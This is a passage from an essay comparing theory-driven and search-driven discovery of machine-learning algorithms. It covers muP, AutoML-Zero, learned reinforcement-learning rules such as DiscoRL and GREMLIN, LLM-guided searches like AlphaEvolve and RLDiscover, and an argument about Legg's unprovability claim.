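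Adam, a common training method, changes each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, almost regardless of how large the error signal is. In a layer with n inputs, these changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so their combined effect is about ηn in a simplified calculation. A learning rate that suits 1,000 inputs would therefore move the output about ten times too far with 10,000. Dividing η by n removes the problem. Yang and Hu derived a correction of this kind for each type of layer and called the resulting scheme the maximal update parametrisation, or muP.

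Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the theory to transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as the training. They still had to find the learning rate by trying many values on the small model, and used the theory only to carry it over to a wider one. For changes in depth or in the length of training, they relied mainly on tests.

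### Evolving an algorithm from an empty program

Computers can also run the trials. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms, starting from empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. The search built these parts from a set of 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, without derivatives or anything specific to machine learning. It repeatedly took the best program from a small random sample, copied it with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

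Good programs are rare in such a space. For the simple task of fitting a linear relationship, random search found one acceptable program in ten million, and evolution was about five times as efficient. The researchers also used a small neural network to generate tasks, and allowed only the operations that such a network needs. When there was one task, evolution copied the network's weights into the program, but with 100 tasks it had to find different weights for each, and it rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

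The main experiment used pairs of image classes and the full set of operations. The best evolved program classified 84.06 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 82.22 per cent for a two-layer neural network and 77.65 per cent for a linear method. Real and colleagues used as much computing to tune the two hand-designed methods as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

To understand the program they had found, the researchers removed redundant instructions and disabled parts of it to see which ones helped. Some features were familiar, such as adding noise to the data, but the researchers could not explain others. For example, when the images came from ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the network's own weights. The researchers also acknowledged that their design still favoured some algorithms. It handled one example at a time,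 for instance, so it could not easily find methods that compare examples in batches.

### A learning rule that no person wrote

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for a rule for learning from rewards. At the time, nobody knew whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later published a much stronger rule in *Nature*.

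The DiscoRL learning rule is itself a neural network. It takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs targets for the agent to adjust towards. At first its weights are random, so the targets are useless. Many agents are trained with the rule in different games. The system calculates how small changes to the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, then changes the rule to increase those rewards. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. The researchers later found that some of these predictions had come to signal large rewards ahead.

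The team discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 environments. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including on games not used in the discovery. They improved as the team added environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) says it is still an open question how such a rule behaves when an agent's teammates are also learning.

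The human-designed games may give this search important information. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether random games could replace them by training a rule of the same kind on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The trained rule did better than its untrained version in all 26 games tested. The table gives average scores on the six human-designed games, where higher is better. DQN is a hand-designed method that a DeepMind team including Legg published in 2015.

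| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scored below DQN on all six Atari games. This may be because random games are a poorer source of information, but Gaspard also used far less computing, about 616 GPU-hours, whereas the discovery of Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. The agents were small networks that read the Atari machine's memory instead of images, so this did not test DiscoRL at full strength.

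### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model write the changes instead of making them at random. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the method as evolution guided by an automatic score, so it suits problems whose answers a program can evaluate. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to learning in multiplayer games. The search begins with the standard code for an existing method. Gemini 2.5 Pro modifies the code, and the system scores each new version by how little an opponent could gain against the strategies that version learns.

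In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) divided three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, into five components. A language model first rewrote one component at a time and then several together. Training all 230 candidates in full would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. The researchers cut this to about 87 by giving most candidates only a short trial and fully training just five finalists.

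The winning program beat its starting point on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8 per cent for SAC, 83.6 per cent for PPO and 32.1 per cent for DQN. But much of the improvement came from weak starting code. When the search started from good open-source versions of SAC, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, evolution raised the score of the team's own version from 5,094 to 9,054, while the open-source version scored 11,002 before any evolution.

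Luck also affects these figures. On one robotic task, the winner's average score was 141 times the baseline, but its three training runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The team also reported the same full-length runs it had used to choose each winner, which tends to exaggerate small gains, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. The repeated discoveries are better evidence. In 16 of 17 tasks, the best SAC program replaced squared error with a measure that gives less weight to large errors. Li and colleagues explain that squared error lets a few large mistakes dominate learning.

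Statisticians have used such measures since the 1960s, however, and the language model had probably read about them. The searches differed greatly in how much human knowledge they started with:

| Search | Starting point | What people fixed | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | Three-part structure, 65 operations | Labelled images |
| DiscoRL | Random neural network | Design of the agents, form of the rule | Games and scoring written by people |
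| GREMLIN | Random neural network | Same design, recipe for generating games | Randomly generated games |
| AlphaEvolve, for multi-player games | Standard code | Scoring method | Test games, a trained language model |
| RLDiscover | Working code | Five components, network size | Simulated tasks, a trained language model |

A search that uses a language model also draws on decades of published theory, so it does not rely on trial alone. Other factors can be controlled. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same network and optimiser for every method, so that differences in performance come from the learning rule. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the different kinds of search.

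Researchers can also combine proof with search. Some have searched only within a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that all have a theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee covers whichever algorithm they select through trials.

### Whether theory is still too hard to work with

Legg's weaker reason for expecting experiment to take over was that very complex theories are hard to work with. AI systems have made this easier, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, and they look suited to filling some of the gaps in the cases above. For example, an AI system could attempt the convergence proof that Hutter and Legg's rule still needed.

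But theorists who study learning often have no statement as precise as the Riemann hypothesis to prove. To prove that a transformer will learn well from ordinary text, they would need a mathematical description of ordinary text that is accurate enough to be useful and simple enough to reason about, and nobody has one. A better prover wouldn't supply that description, and the obvious way to check a proposed one is to run an experiment comparing it with real text.

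AI is also making experiments easier. In the search by Li and colleagues, a language model wrote the candidate programs and an automated system ran and scored them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports on OpenAI's post about how it uses AI to speed up its research.

For now, I think these trends favour finding new designs by trial, because a researcher can test a design without first describing the data mathematically. AI systems can propose and run many more tests, but each test still needs computing power, and the largest training runs remain too expensive to repeat. Derivation is most useful for those runs, as muP was. Better provers could make such results more common, so the balance between trial and derivation may differ across the field.

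### Whether unprovability explains the record

The record fits Legg's milder wording, that the work becomes "mainly an experimental endeavour", but not the stronger wording, that it "can only be" experimental, because theory supplied the central idea in both muP and the temporal-difference rule. These few well-known cases are not a fair sample, though, since failed derivations and failed trials both tend to go unpublished.

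Even if every strong learning method had been found by trial, that would not confirm Legg's explanation from incompleteness. His theorem is about programs that belong to P_n for large n, and none of these methods produces one. For example, suppose a language model with fixed weights always gives its most likely guess and reads at most the last million symbols, and the data endlessly repeats a block of 1,000,001 zeros followed by a 1. In each block, the model sees a million zeros at two consecutive steps, but the next symbol is a 0 the first time and a 1 the second. It must make the same guess both times, so it makes at least one error in every block. Yet a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print this sequence, since the number 1,000,001 takes only 20 bits to write.

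If a system's memory has a fixed size, neither adding parameters nor letting it continue to learn helps. A deterministic system with M bits of memory has at most 2^M internal states. During a run of 2^M zeros it must return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself and cannot predict when the run will end. A program that forever prints such runs, each followed by a 1, needs only about log₂ M bits plus a fixed amount of code. For a petabyte of memory, log₂ M is about 53.

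This argument would not apply to the methods if they had unlimited memory, but the lower bound on the length of powerful predictors would still exclude them from P_n once n was much larger than the length of their code and built-in data. For large n, the statement that one of these systems belongs to P_n is therefore false, which is enough to explain why nobody has proved it.
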